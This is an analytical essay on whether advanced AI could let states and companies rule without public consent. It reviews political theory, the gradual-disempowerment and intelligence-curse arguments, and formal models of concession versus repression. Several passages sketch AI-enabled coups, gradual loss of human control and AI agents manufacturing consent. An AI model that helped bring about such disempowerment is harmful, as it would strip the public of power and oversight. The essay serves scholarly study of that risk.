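# Advanced AI and the Need for Public Consent: Theory, Historical Evidence and Current Practice

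## What public consent means here, and why AI might make it unnecessary

Public consent is the willingness of a population to accept and cooperate with those who rule it. People show it by voting, paying taxes, obeying laws and not revolting. Rulers have usually needed a good deal of it, because they depend on people to grow food, pay taxes, carry weapons and keep records. Since 2025, several researchers and the head of one of the largest AI companies have argued that advanced AI could end that need. Advanced AI means AI that can do most of the work people now do, including administration, policing and, with robots, fighting. If AI did this work, the companies that build it (developers) and the states that use it might be able to govern without caring much whether the public cooperated.

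The worry that AI might make public consent unnecessary builds on David Hume's eighteenth-century essay *Of the First Principles of Government*. Hume found it surprising how easily the many submit to the few. Since the governed are always the stronger side, he reasoned, a government can rest only on people's belief that it serves them or has a right to rule. He applied this even to despots. A Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, but he still had to win over his guards. Armed machines would not need winning over, and much of the modern argument follows from that difference.

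### Rightful authority, elections and everyday cooperation

Philosophers mostly treat consent as what makes authority rightful. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) recounts, John Locke held in the seventeenth century that nobody can be subjected to another's political power without agreeing to it. Hume objected that almost every state began in violence. Immanuel Kant accepted the objection and turned the social contract into a thought experiment, in which a law is just only if everyone could have agreed to it. AI changes little about this moral argument. By Locke's standard, a government that ignored people it didn't need would be as wrongful as one that ignored its taxpayers, though taxpayers could respond by withholding their taxes.

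Philosophers often call this moral property legitimacy. Social scientists, following Max Weber, use the word for a belief. From here on, legitimacy means the belief, among the public or among officials, that a ruler has a right to obedience. Another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a state's commands can hold because an important subset of its subjects, such as its officials, believes in its authority. Where the officials' belief is enough, a state with fewer officials has fewer people to convince.

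Elections are the most familiar form of consent. They measure it by counting votes, and the franchise (the legal right to vote, and the share of people who hold it) determines whose consent is counted. But votes alone can't remove a government. A defeated government leaves office because its members think they should, or because they expect officials, soldiers and taxpayers to stop obeying them if they stay.

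That obedience is consent in a more practical sense, the everyday cooperation a state needs to function. Gene Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, gave the best-known account of it. He argued that rulers have no power of their own and draw it from six sources: their authority, the number of people who help them, those people's skills, habits of obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. Subjects supply all six and can stop doing so. Workers can halt the economy, clerks can ignore instructions, and soldiers can mutiny. *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, a review of his work, describes this cooperation as either active support or passive acquiescence. Sharp wrote for people planning resistance and was optimistic about their chances, but he added a qualification central to the AI question, that how much people gain by withholding cooperation depends partly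 on the rulers' "relative need" for what they supply. That need is their dependence on the population, meaning how much a ruler or company would lose if ordinary people withheld labour, taxes, military service or obedience.

The political scientist Margaret Levi studied the same cooperation from the government's side. *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi 2019) argues that a government's trustworthiness explains much of why and when people comply with its demands for money and service. Levi, Sachs and Tyler model the link in two steps, from a felt obligation to obey to actual compliance with laws. According to the Skytte Prize citation for Levi's work, many dictatorships have managed without willing compliance, but at great expense, since they have to wall people in, watch them and buy them off, and they still fear revolt. On this view, AI could make public consent unnecessary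 just by making rule without it cheap.

Everyday cooperation has also helped sustain elections. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) traces mass schooling and wider political rights partly to states' need for educated workers and motivated soldiers. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the whole population, and that its implicit social contract may stop working without that need. AI therefore directly threatens the cooperation that supports elections, though the moral and electoral questions remain.

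### The argument in five premises

Writers put the case in different ways, but most versions come down to five premises:

1. Rulers have depended on the population for production, revenue, force and information.
2. This dependence is a main reason they granted rights.
3. Advanced AI can replace people in all four roles.
4. Those in control of it would use it so.
5. No other constraint would hold them.

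If all five premises are true, those in control could rule without public consent, and probably would. But each premise can be partly true. A ruler who needs only a tenth as many soldiers as before still depends on those soldiers, and they may demand a lot in return.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of United States GDP, and that workers' pay has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. But dependence did not always give people power. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, points to medieval peasants, who grew all the food and yet were too poor, scattered and illiterate to act together. He writes the condition as a formula:

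$$\text{Power} \iff (\text{Violence} \lor \text{Work}) \land \text{Coordination}$$

A group has a say if it can threaten force or withhold needed work, and can also organise. An elite, the small group that controls the state, the main productive assets or both, therefore has two ways to deal with a population it needs. It can make concessions, such as rights, payments or a share of power, or it can use repression, meaning force, threats or surveillance that stop people from organising. In Borretti's account, the Soviet state needed its literate, industrial workforce but repressed it, watching and censoring every channel the workers might have used to coordinate.

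The second premise is much harder to establish. Rights spread alongside dependence, but also alongside new moral ideas and rising wealth, and if the moral ideas were the main cause, rights could outlast the dependence. Formal models can show when conceding would be in an elite's interest. Historical statistics and natural experiments (events such as wars, plagues or reforms that changed one factor and left others roughly alone) can show whether elites behaved that way. Borretti acknowledges, against his own view, that rich countries have moved most of their workers into services, where strikes have less power to paralyse the economy, without becoming more authoritarian. He answers that about a fifth of the French economy lies outside services and can still bring the country to a halt. He admits he dislikes this answer because it is hard to falsify. If it is right, democracy could look healthy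 until machines take over the last of the material work.

The third premise is about technology, and it can be assessed using forecasts and studies of AI at work, deployed surveillance and automated weapons. It does not require mass unemployment. Borretti imagines people moving into jobs where the human touch is the product, such as therapy, craft brewing, personal training or podcasting. They might earn well, but no government would worry if they went on strike. The essay *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that power comes less from cleverness than from the authority and trust that lead many people to cooperate. This is a good objection to the idea that intelligence alone would make a machine powerful. It is a weaker objection to the third premise, which is about machines replacing the people whose cooperation a president or general now has to win.

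Evidence on the fourth premise comes from what developers and governments have done with AI so far, and from what earlier elites did with technologies that saved labour or threatened their position. Some of those elites blocked profitable inventions, so a profitable technology is not always adopted.

The fifth premise is probably the most important, and it is the one critics most often dispute. Constitutions, courts, rival states, moral conviction and public opinion might all restrain a ruler who no longer needed the public. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, answers the fear of disempowerment by noting that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That is a reasonable description of the law, but it leaves open whether voting would still affect what governments do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a relevant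 test in its discussion of dependence on AI, which is whether people can take back what they have delegated in practice and not just nominally. Fallback systems and retained human expertise would help preserve that ability. The useful evidence on this premise comes from places where a government's need for its people fell but its institutions survived, and from surveys of what the public would accept.

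### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) is the broader of the two main statements of the argument. AI researchers normally use the word "alignment" for single AI systems, but Kulveit and colleagues apply it to whole economies, cultures and states, meaning the degree to which these produce what people want. People keep them aligned explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, by being necessary. For example, an economy that runs on workers has to keep them alive and reasonably capable. The implicit part is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

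The paper describes three ways the state depends on people. First, governments live largely on taxes from people's work, so they have a reason to keep people productive. If AI generates most of the output, they have a reason to look after AI companies instead. Second, soldiers and police come from the population, so a government that treats the population too badly risks security-force defection, in which soldiers or police refuse to carry out orders against the public. Third, human officials, judges and clerks apply the law with some discretion. Machines could take over each of these jobs, and better surveillance could make protest easier to predict and stop.

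This outcome could come about without anyone wanting it. States would automate their armies and offices because rivals were doing so, because it cost less, and because software does not take bribes or build its own power base. Many of the early results would be welcome, such as less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections would continue and politicians would still sign the laws, but they would rely on AI to work out which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing ones meant. With each step, the state would lose less by disappointing its citizens.

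The paper's most useful point may be that if AI takes people's wages, taxing AI to pay everyone an income would make citizens financially dependent on the state. The state would then have the economic leverage that citizens had when it depended on their money. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the payments solve an economic problem by making everyone more reliant on the state's goodwill at a time when the state has less and less reason to provide it.

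The argument is conceptual. It includes no estimate of how fast the process would run or how much less a state must depend on its citizens before its behaviour changes. The evidence for the political half is mainly illustrative, such as the democratic transitions in South Korea and Taiwan after decades of investment in education. The claim is also hard to test because, as the paper remarks, nobody has seen a society without implicit alignment. Kulveit and colleagues do not think the outcome is inevitable, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

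### The intelligence curse

In their April 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that powerful actors (states, corporations and large bureaucracies) care about ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can affect who stays in power. A state builds schools because educated citizens earn more and pay more tax. Technology firms offer stock options and free meals because engineers can leave. The curse is that once AI does the work, powerful actors lose the incentive to make these investments and stop making them.

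The term "intelligence curse" alludes to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and leave more of their people poor. The comparison is with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and need little tax from their citizens. *The Intelligence Curse* proposes government revenue as an indicator. The curse is taking hold when a government begins to depend on AI companies for revenue the way oil states depend on oil. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil, because oil runs out, which gives a government some reason to develop its people, and because an oil state still needs humans to run the wells, the ministries and the army.

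The evidence on taxation bears on how well the oil analogy survives statistical testing, but some of its users plainly overstate it. *Position* (2026), a policy paper that urges governments to tax AI before they lose all incentive to do so, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Drago and Laine instead treat Oman and Norway as exceptions that need explaining. Norway had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil. For Oman, they accept the account that the threat of revolt pushed an autocrat into building a welfare state.

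The Omani case is the more troubling for them, because it suggests that even a ruler who doesn't need taxes may have to buy consent. They reply that the underlying incentive to neglect people remains, that a ruler who has bought off a revolt can go back to repression later, and that advanced AI would let a state spot nearly every threat early and defeat an armed rising with cheap drones. Their response rests mostly on the third point, which depends entirely on what surveillance and autonomous weapons can do.

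*The Intelligence Curse* concedes that incentives do not decide everything, because cultures and institutions have great inertia, but it argues that competition between states wears this inertia down over time. Its example is the shift from bronze to iron. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons favoured a small elite of chariot-riding warriors. Iron could arm whole infantries, and power and wealth then spread more widely. Both outcomes came about whether or not rulers wanted them, because those who organised for the wrong metal lost.

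The two works differ most over the fourth premise. In Drago and Laine's account, somebody decides to close the schools, or at least not to fund them, and could decide otherwise if the incentives changed. They therefore propose technology that keeps people economically useful. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, there may be no such decision, only many sensible acts of delegation, so a search for bad intentions among developers or ministers would miss the process that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes.

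### Coups and AI takeovers

Both works are about a gradual loss of public leverage rather than a sudden seizure of power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats AI-enabled coups, in which a small group takes over an automated military or builds one, as a separate danger. It also links the two subjects, since dictators have always needed a coalition of supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and AI that obeyed the dictator would remove that need. The loss of leverage could take decades, with every step legal, whereas a coup is over in days and openly breaks the law. Drago and Laine expect the slower course, with several competing powers, because robots and real-world data will take longer to improve than software.

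The argument also differs from the fear that AI will turn on humans in general. Amodei distinguishes three dangers: AI disempowering humanity, governments coercing citizens, and ordinary people losing their economic leverage to a wealthy few. In the last two, the AI can do exactly what its owners tell it to. Perfectly obedient AI would not turn on its makers, but it would make the problem discussed here worse because it would never refuse an order to fire on a crowd. The distinction is less clear in the final stage of *Gradual Disempowerment*, where politicians and owners lose control too. Before that stage, some humans are still in charge, and the argument is about whether they need everyone else.

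### Consent that nobody needs and consent that a ruler manufactures

Amodei also imagines an AI agent that gets to know a person over years and shapes all of that person's opinions. With millions of such agents, a leader could manufacture consent, securing loyalty under repression that would make most populations rebel. A ruler who does this still needs people to work, fight or keep quiet. Without that need, the ruler could ignore what people think, so heavy spending on persuasion is a sign that some dependence remains.

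People whose loyalty is manufactured still have leverage and could use it if they came to see things differently, whereas people whom nobody needs may understand their situation fully and be unable to do anything about it. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adds a moral objection to manufactured agreement, which is that a consensus AI produces by persuasion lacks the civic learning that makes agreement valuable and ultimately binding. This objection matters for rightful authority, but a ruler who wants only obedience has no reason to care about it. Experiments on propaganda can test how far AI can change people's political views. If it can change them, a ruler might use it mainly during the transition, to keep the remaining soldiers, technicians and taxpayers loyal until machines had replaced them.

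## Formal models of when rulers concede and when they repress

If rulers granted rights because they needed their people, it should be possible to identify when granting rights served them better than refusing. Economists and political scientists have tried to do this with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others will do. Their models separate kinds of dependence that usually occur together, such as needing people's work and fearing their anger. This distinction matters because AI may not remove every kind of dependence at once. The models cannot prove, however, that a real parliament reasoned in the way they assume.

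### A passing threat and a promise nobody believes

The best-known model comes from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They ask why the rich in several Western countries gave the vote to poorer people during the nineteenth century, when the poor were likely to use it to tax them. They argue that the rich feared a revolution and had no other promise that the poor would believe.

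The model has two players, the poor and the elite. The poor make up a share $\lambda$ of the population, more than half, and each owns assets $h^p$, which combine land, skills and equipment. Each member of the elite owns more, $h^r$, and the population average is $H$. A unit of assets produces $A$ in the market, where the government can tax the output, or a smaller amount $B$ at home, where it can't. Any tax rate above $(A-B)/A$ would drive everyone into home production and raise nothing. Everyone pays the same rate and receives the same payment back, so taxes move money from rich to poor.

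At first only the elite governs. The poor can overthrow it at any time, and in the model a revolution always succeeds and leaves the elite with nothing. But the fighting destroys part of the economy, so that only a share $\mu$ survives. In quiet years $\mu$ is zero and revolt is pointless. With probability $q$ a year brings a crisis, such as a lost war or a slump, in which $\mu$ rises to $\mu^h$. The elite then decides whether to extend the vote or merely set a tax, and the poor decide whether to revolt. If they expect no help now or later, they revolt when

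$$\frac{\mu^h H}{\lambda} > h^p$$

that is, when each poor person's share of what survives is worth more than what that person already owns.

The elite could buy the poor off by taxing itself, but the crisis will pass. Once it does, the elite has no reason to go on paying, and the poor know this in advance. The most that the elite can offer while keeping power is worth

$$\hat V(q)=\frac{Bh^p+(A-B)H-\delta(1-q)(A-B)(H-h^p)}{1-\delta}$$

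to a poor person, where $\delta$ is the weight people give to next year relative to this one. $Bh^p+(A-B)H$ is that person's yearly income with taxes at their maximum. The term after the minus sign is the money the person expects to lose in quiet years, when the payments stop. A revolution is worth

$$V(R)=\frac{\mu^h A H}{\lambda(1-\delta)}$$

and if that is more than $\hat V(q)$, no offer of money will prevent it.

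The vote solves the problem because it lets the poor, who are the majority, set the tax in quiet years as well as in crises. They then receive the full $Bh^p+(A-B)H$ every year. Extending the vote prevents the revolution as long as

$$Bh^p+(A-B)H>\frac{\mu^h A H}{\lambda}$$

The elite pays more tax than it would like, but it keeps its property.

Whether the elite has to go that far depends on how often crises come. At some value $q^*$, the best offer of money is worth exactly as much as a revolution. If crises are rarer than that, the elite extends the vote. If they are more frequent, payments are enough, because the next crisis is never far off and the elite will have to pay again. Oddly, then, a well-organised working class is less likely to get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state without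 extending the vote while Britain and France extended it. (The cut-off is not quite as sharp as this suggests. Just below it, poor people who expected the vote at the next crisis might accept money in this one, which would tempt the elite to delay.)

An elite can also hand over assets, which are harder to take back than a yearly payment. Acemoglu and Robinson interpret the land reforms in South Korea and Taiwan this way. Under threat from communism, South Korea redistributed half of its farmland and Taiwan about a quarter, and neither became a democracy until much later. A government that wanted to reassure a public it no longer needed might give people shares in AI companies instead of a monthly income. The security of those shares would depend on the courts.

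Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, suggests that the threat of revolution passes because people get used to being poorer. Ova uses estimates from happiness research of how fast people adapt to calculate that a sharp fall in living standards opens a window for revolution of roughly four to nine years. If that is right, a government facing mass unemployment from AI would have to keep the peace through concessions or repression for less than a decade.

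### What AI would change in this model

The poor in this model can revolt but cannot strike. That matters in the simplified version that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) wrote to explain the Nobel prize, where the elite lives partly on taxes from everyone else. If a revolt would be too destructive to be worth attempting, people's productivity does not protect them, and the elite still takes all it can even though this pushes them into less productive work and makes the country poorer.

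So on this theory, mass unemployment alone would not take away people's rights. If AI made the owners of capital richer and changed nothing else, it would even strengthen the public's bargaining position, because there would be more wealth to seize. Suppose AI raised average assets $H$ tenfold and left the poor with what they had. The share of assets that must survive a revolt to make it worth attempting would then fall to a tenth of its previous level. The threat of revolt would disappear only if surveillance and automated weapons made revolt harder faster than AI made it more rewarding.

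AI could also make the vote a less credible concession. The vote is credible only because the elite can't easily take it back, and Acemoglu and Robinson assume that it never does. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences defends this assumption by arguing that parties and trade unions grow up around elections, and that the majority has more control over the army in a democracy than it had before. It adds that all 27 countries that one dataset counts as democracies in 1920 were democracies in 2020, but comparing only those two years misses Germany under Hitler. AI threatens the argument about the army, because if a few people controlled an automated force, they could withdraw the vote as easily as a payment.

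The Academy also considers the case where a third party could enforce a deal between the two sides. The elite then never gives up power, however strong the threat, because it can always find a settlement that leaves both sides better off than fighting would. Democracy therefore arises in the model only because promises are unreliable without such enforcement.

### When repression costs less than the vote

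The 2000 model has no police. Acemoglu and Robinson (2005), in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, add repression as a third option, and argue that elites create democracy when repression is expensive and people don't believe their promises. An earlier paper gives the condition in its simplest form. Acemoglu and Robinson (1999), in *Democratization or Repression?*, set average income at 1 and a rich person's income at $h^r$, which is higher. If democracy brings a tax rate $\tau$, and collecting the tax wastes an amount $C(\tau)$, a rich person loses $\tau(h^r-1)+C(\tau)$. When repression costs $m$, the elite prefers it to democracy if

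$$m<\tau(h^r-1)+C(\tau)$$

Cheap force and high inequality both make repression more likely, and AI could bring both. Inequality has two opposing effects. It makes the poor harder to buy off with money alone, which helped persuade the rich to extend the vote in the 2000 model, but it also increases what the rich would lose by extending it. If force is cheap enough, the second effect outweighs the first and the rich choose repression.

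The 1999 paper is mainly about a different question, which is why elites sometimes jump from repression to full democracy without trying something in between. An elite may be tough (it can repress at no cost), flexible (it can repress at a price) or weak (it can't repress at all). If the poor can tell which it is, a tough elite concedes nothing, a flexible one makes a limited concession and a weak one gives everyone the vote. If they can't tell, a limited concession looks like weakness. Let $p^W$ and $p^F$ be the chances that the elite is weak or flexible, $\Omega$ the gain from a successful revolution and $\Gamma$ the cost of a failed one. The poor answer a limited concession with an attempted revolution if

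$$\frac{p^W\Omega-p^F\Gamma}{p^W+p^F}>\Delta^p$$

where $\Delta^p$ is what the concession is worth to them. An elite that expects this reaction has to choose between repression and full democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Louis XVI, who called the Estates-General in 1789 and so revealed how weak he was, and Argentina's landowners, who in 1912 conceded far more than they seemed to need to.

A government whose drones everyone can see would have little to fear from looking weak, so it could safely make small concessions, but in this model it has no reason to make any.

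### How many supporters a ruler needs

In the models so far, the threat to the ruler comes from outside the elite. Selectorate theory focuses on the people a ruler relies on for support. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate, of size $S$, is everyone with a formal say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition, of size $W$, is the members of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. In a democracy the coalition may be around half the voters, and in a military dictatorship it may be a few dozen officers.

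A ruler with revenue $M$ can spend it on private rewards, which go only to coalition members, or on public goods such as clean water and safe streets, which everyone enjoys. If a unit of public goods costs $p$, buying $x$ units and giving each supporter a reward of $g$ requires

$$px+Wg\le M$$

The more supporters a ruler has to reward, the more a given reward costs in total. A ruler with $100 million to spend can pay 1,000 supporters $100,000 each. Split among ten million supporters, the same money comes to $10 each, and they would probably prefer a water system. In this theory, rulers provide good public services because they need many people's support, whether or not they care about those people.

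The ratio $W/S$ also matters. A supporter who switches to a challenger has roughly a $W/S$ chance of a lasting place in the new coalition. When a small coalition is drawn from a large selectorate, its members know the ruler could easily replace them, so they stay loyal for small rewards and the ruler keeps the rest.

This is probably the closest formal match to the argument about AI and dependence. If machines took over the work of officers, clerks and police, $W$ would fall without any change to the law or the number of voters. Public services would then get worse even if nobody considered revolting. But the coalition can't shrink to nothing while the machines need people to run them, and those people might have a lot of bargaining power. If only twenty engineers could operate a country's automated army, with nobody to replace them, $W/S$ would be 1 and each could demand a great deal. A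 ruler would be better off with systems that thousands of people could run, or that ran themselves.

The evidence for the theory is disputed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone reported in 2008 that many of its statistical findings disappear after a proper adjustment for how democratic each country is. The original version leaves out revolution. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith added it in 2010 and concluded that a threatened ruler's response depends on the source of the government's revenue. Rulers who need people's labour tend to provide more public goods, while those who rely on oil or foreign aid tend to restrict the freedoms that help people organise, such as a free press.

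### Automation and repression

In the models above, technology stays the same. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr let it change in *Automation and Repression* (June 2026), and ask what owners would do if automation made workers both poorer and angrier.

The economy consists of many tasks, and either capital or labour can do each of them. Capitalists own all the capital, $K$, and workers live on wages. As more tasks are automated, labour's share of national income, $s_L$, falls and capital's share, $s_K$, rises. In a free market, firms automate up to the point that maximises total output. Capitalists as a group would prefer more automation, because it would reduce output slightly but increase their share of it.

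Some of the workers then get a chance to revolt, which succeeds if enough of them join. Each has a slightly different private impression of how strong the regime is, and none can be sure what the others will do. Game theorists call this a global game, and the uncertainty is useful to them because it leads to one definite prediction. In the simplest case, the regime survives with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{\beta}\cdot\frac{s_L}{s_K}$$

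where $\beta$ measures the strength of the threat of revolt, meaning how much workers value taking part in a successful one relative to the capital income at stake. Workers with good wages have more to lose by revolting, and richer owners are a more tempting target. If a revolt succeeds, the owners lose everything.

No single firm takes this danger into account when it buys a robot. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore introduce a "capitalist state", a government that acts for all owners. It can limit automation, tax income at a rate $\tau$ to provide public goods, or repress. Workers value the public goods at $\alpha$ per unit of spending, with $\alpha$ above 2. Repression costs a share $R$ of output and reduces the chance of a successful revolt to a small number $\chi$. The table gives the results, where $Y$ is output.

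| Policy | Chance that the regime survives | Owners' expected income | Automation compared with a free market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit automation only | $s_L/(\beta s_K)$ | $s_LY/\beta$ | Much lower |
| Redistribute | $[s_L(1-\tau)+\alpha\tau]/(\beta s_K)$ | $[s_L(1-\tau)+\alpha\tau](1-\tau)Y/\beta$ | Lower |
| Repress | $1-\chi$ | $(1-\chi)(s_K-R)Y$ | Higher |

In the first row, the government serves only the owners and can do nothing but limit automation. It still ends up maximising total wages, because every gain to capital brings an equal increase in the danger of revolt.

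Repression removes that restraint. Since its cost doesn't depend on how unequal the country is, the state can automate as much as the owners like. It even automates beyond the level they would choose if there were no threat, because a higher capital share makes the bill for repression easier to bear. Redistribution gets more expensive as automation advances. The best tax rate for the owners is

$$\tau^*=\frac{\alpha-2s_L}{2\alpha-2s_L}$$

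which rises to one half as labour's share falls to zero. The taxes also protect the owners less well, since the regime's chance of survival falls as capital's share grows. Automation thus makes repression more attractive, and repression makes room for more automation. This is the paper's main result.

The state represses when the threat of revolt, $\beta$, is above a threshold that falls as capital accumulates. In a fully automated economy the threshold is

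$$\bar\beta=\frac{\alpha}{4(1-\chi)(1-R)}$$

There are then three possible histories. If the threat is below this long-run threshold, the state redistributes permanently. If the threat is stronger but the country has little capital, the state redistributes at first and switches to repression once the country is rich enough. If the threat is stronger still, or the country already has plenty of capital, the state represses from the start. The middle case is the most worrying for anyone reassured by a generous early response to AI, because redistribution ends even though the owners' preferences have not changed.

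In one of the paper's numerical examples, repression takes 65% of output and leaves a 5% chance of a successful revolt. Near full automation, redistribution would let owners keep half of output but with only about a 62% chance of survival, for an expected share of 31%. Repression leaves them 35% of output with a 95% chance of survival, for an expected share of 33%. They therefore repress, even though capital would grow at 10% per period under redistribution if no revolt succeeded, compared with only 4% under repression.

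The exception for weak threats is narrower than it first appears. Redistribution in a fully automated economy leaves the owners with at most half of output, and they might still lose that. They can therefore choose it permanently only if repression would leave them with less than half, which requires $(1-\chi)(1-R)$ to be below one half. Few states have spent close to half their output on controlling their own people. However, Acemoglu and colleagues leave out of their analysis any threat so weak that payments could end it completely. This may be the most important exception, because the owners would do better to pay if people would be fully satisfied with payments that cost less than repression.

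The conclusion also holds in two extensions of the model. In the first, firms invent new tasks for people to do, as they have in the past, but the threshold for repression does not change. In the second, the country starts as a democracy, and the owners eventually prefer a coup. When capital is abundant, they prefer one once the tax rate exceeds $1-(1-\chi)(1-R)$. If repression took 10% of output and failed 5% of the time, they would prefer a coup at any tax rate above 14.5%, which is well below what rich democracies collect now. Neither extension assumes that AI makes repression cheaper. Acemoglu and colleagues note that it might, which would strengthen their result.

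Much depends on the assumption that repression works equally well however unequal the country becomes. If people with nothing left to lose fight harder, the chance of a successful revolt under repression would rise with automation, and repression would lose some of its advantage. The model also has no soldiers who might refuse an order. Those who might revolt are a small part of the workforce, so strikes play no role, and a country halfway to full automation could be more vulnerable to strikes than these results suggest. The long-run results describe what happens if no revolt ever succeeds, but under redistribution the chance that none has succeeded falls to zero over time. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the paper as a first step and ask for systematic evidence, but offer little themselves beyond a few historical cases. In Mexico, the state repressed miners who feared for their jobs, while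 in the United States the authorities found ways to compensate miners after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943.

Ova uses the same kind of mathematics to argue that revolt has become very unlikely, because personalised news feeds prevent people from knowing what everyone else knows. People in a city square or watching the same television channel can see that others are angry too, whereas a million people with separate feeds can share a grievance without finding out that others feel the same. This may make revolt harder, but the workers in *Automation and Repression* also have only private information, and they still revolt successfully often enough that owners will pay heavily to stop them.

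### An illustrative example and the argument from abundance

The basic choice comes down to comparing three costs. The numbers below are illustrative and describe no real country.

| Cost to the elite | Output 100, without AI | Output 1,000, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leave unrest unanswered | 60 | 10 |
| Repress | 30 | 5 |
| Concede | 20 | 20 |
| Cheapest choice | Concede | Repress |

Without AI, unrest would stop production and repression would need a large army, so the elite concedes. With AI, factories keep running during a general strike and machines do most of the policing. Conceding costs the elite the same as before, but it now costs more than either repressing the unrest or ignoring it.

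Now suppose the elite places some value on treating the public well, whether from kindness, religion or a wish to live in a contented country. If that value is $v$, conceding really costs $20-v$, and the elite prefers it to repression when

$$20-v<5,\quad\text{so}\quad v>15$$

Fifteen is 1.5% of the new output, compared with 15% of the old. According to the argument from abundance, AI may remove the selfish reason to look after people, but it also makes looking after them so cheap that a mild preference for doing so could be enough. Plenty of people give more than 1.5% of their income to charity. The low cost also weakens the claim that competition between states would force out any generosity, since a country would rarely lose to a rival over 1.5% of its output.

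The argument depends heavily on the concession still costing 20. That is plausible if people want food, housing and medical care, which AI should make cheaper, but less so if they want the fifth of output they had before. The concession would then cost 200, and to concede, the elite would have to value the public's welfare at more than 195, or 19.5% of output. In *Automation and Repression*, the owners' best tax rate approaches one half. Abundance therefore gives more reason to expect that people will live comfortably than that they will be equal.

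It is an even weaker reason to expect people to keep power. A vote that counts lets the public decide how much the elite will pay, and even a generous elite may prefer to decide that itself. But generosity without a vote has the same weakness as the promise in the 2000 model, because the current elite may be sincere while its successors may value the public at 14. An elite that enjoys dominating people would have a negative $v$, and abundance would also give it the means to be cruel.

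### Owners who need customers

Those who own the machines may have a selfish reason to keep the public prosperous, because they need customers. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) examines this idea with a model in which people buy goods in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. Anyone can make each good by an old method. For each good, one owner, whom Saint-Paul calls an oligarch, can mass-produce it more cheaply, but needs skilled staff and enough customers to cover their pay. AI replaces the skilled staff, which cuts costs for every oligarch but also eliminates the middle class that bought the more expensive goods.

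Everyone then earns the same wage $l$ for unskilled work, plus a basic income that the government funds with a tax $\tau$ on profits. If the old method costs $c_O$ per unit and the new one $c_N$, the number of different goods that people can afford is

$$j^*=\frac{l}{c_O(1-\tau)+c_N\tau}$$

A higher tax gives people more money, so they can afford more goods. An oligarch whose product is slightly too expensive for most people therefore wants a tax high enough for them to afford it. An oligarch who makes bread wants no tax, because people buy bread anyway.

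Which oligarchs prevail depends on how politics works. If one luxury producer controls policy, he chooses a basic income, or restrictions on AI if the government can't collect enough tax to pay for one. If the oligarchs compete by lobbying, the makers of necessities outbid the others because they sell to a larger market. They accept AI as long as they expect little redistribution, and if lobbying also decides the tax rate, they get it set to zero.

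So the need for customers gives the public only weak protection. In Saint-Paul's equations, the oligarchs' combined profits after tax fall whenever the tax rises, since they get back only part of the money they hand out. A luxury producer gains from a basic income only because other oligarchs help to pay for it. The workers in the model also still earn wages and make the goods. If machines did that work as well, owners could have them build whatever the owners wanted and trade the rest with one another. Consumer spending is large because most income now goes to people who spend it on consumer goods, and it could change if the income went to other people.

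### Elites that disagree

In Saint-Paul's model the oligarchs want different things, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson treat the elite as one player. Real elites often split, and a losing faction may look for allies outside the elite. Acemoglu and Robinson consider two explanations of why the vote was extended that start from such splits. In one, a party extends the vote hoping the new voters will be grateful. In the other, a middle class that holds power only some of the time gives the vote to poorer people who also want to tax the rich. They conclude that neither was the main cause in Britain, France, Germany or Sweden.

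Both explanations require the public to have something a faction wants, which is the more important point for AI. Disraeli and Gladstone could compete for working-class votes because votes decided who governed. If two AI companies or two generals used automated forces to fight for control of a state, popular support might not help either side.

Division could help the public in another way, though. In *Automation and Repression*, owners who act separately ignore the risk of revolt when they automate, and they need a common government to organise repression or redistribution. If they can't agree on one, or on who should pay for it, the danger of revolt remains and so does some of the public's leverage. Models with a united elite therefore probably overstate how fast the public would lose that leverage.

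### Beliefs about what is right

The models leave out what people think they owe each other. Acemoglu and Robinson discuss the theory that the elite extended the vote because Enlightenment ideas had changed its values. They object that these ideas were well known across Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet elites in Sweden and Germany extended the vote long after elites in Britain and France. They argue that unrest and inequality better explain the timing of reform. Later statistical tests of the link between unrest and reform give them some support.

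But Acemoglu and Robinson make an exception for women's suffrage, which they attribute mostly to changing social values. British suffragettes burned letter boxes and cut telegraph wires but never threatened a revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson see no conflict with their theory, because giving women the vote did not move much money from rich to poor. On their account, values decided the matter when the concession cost the rich little. The argument from abundance describes the same situation, which suggests that what the powerful believe about other people could matter more after AI than before.

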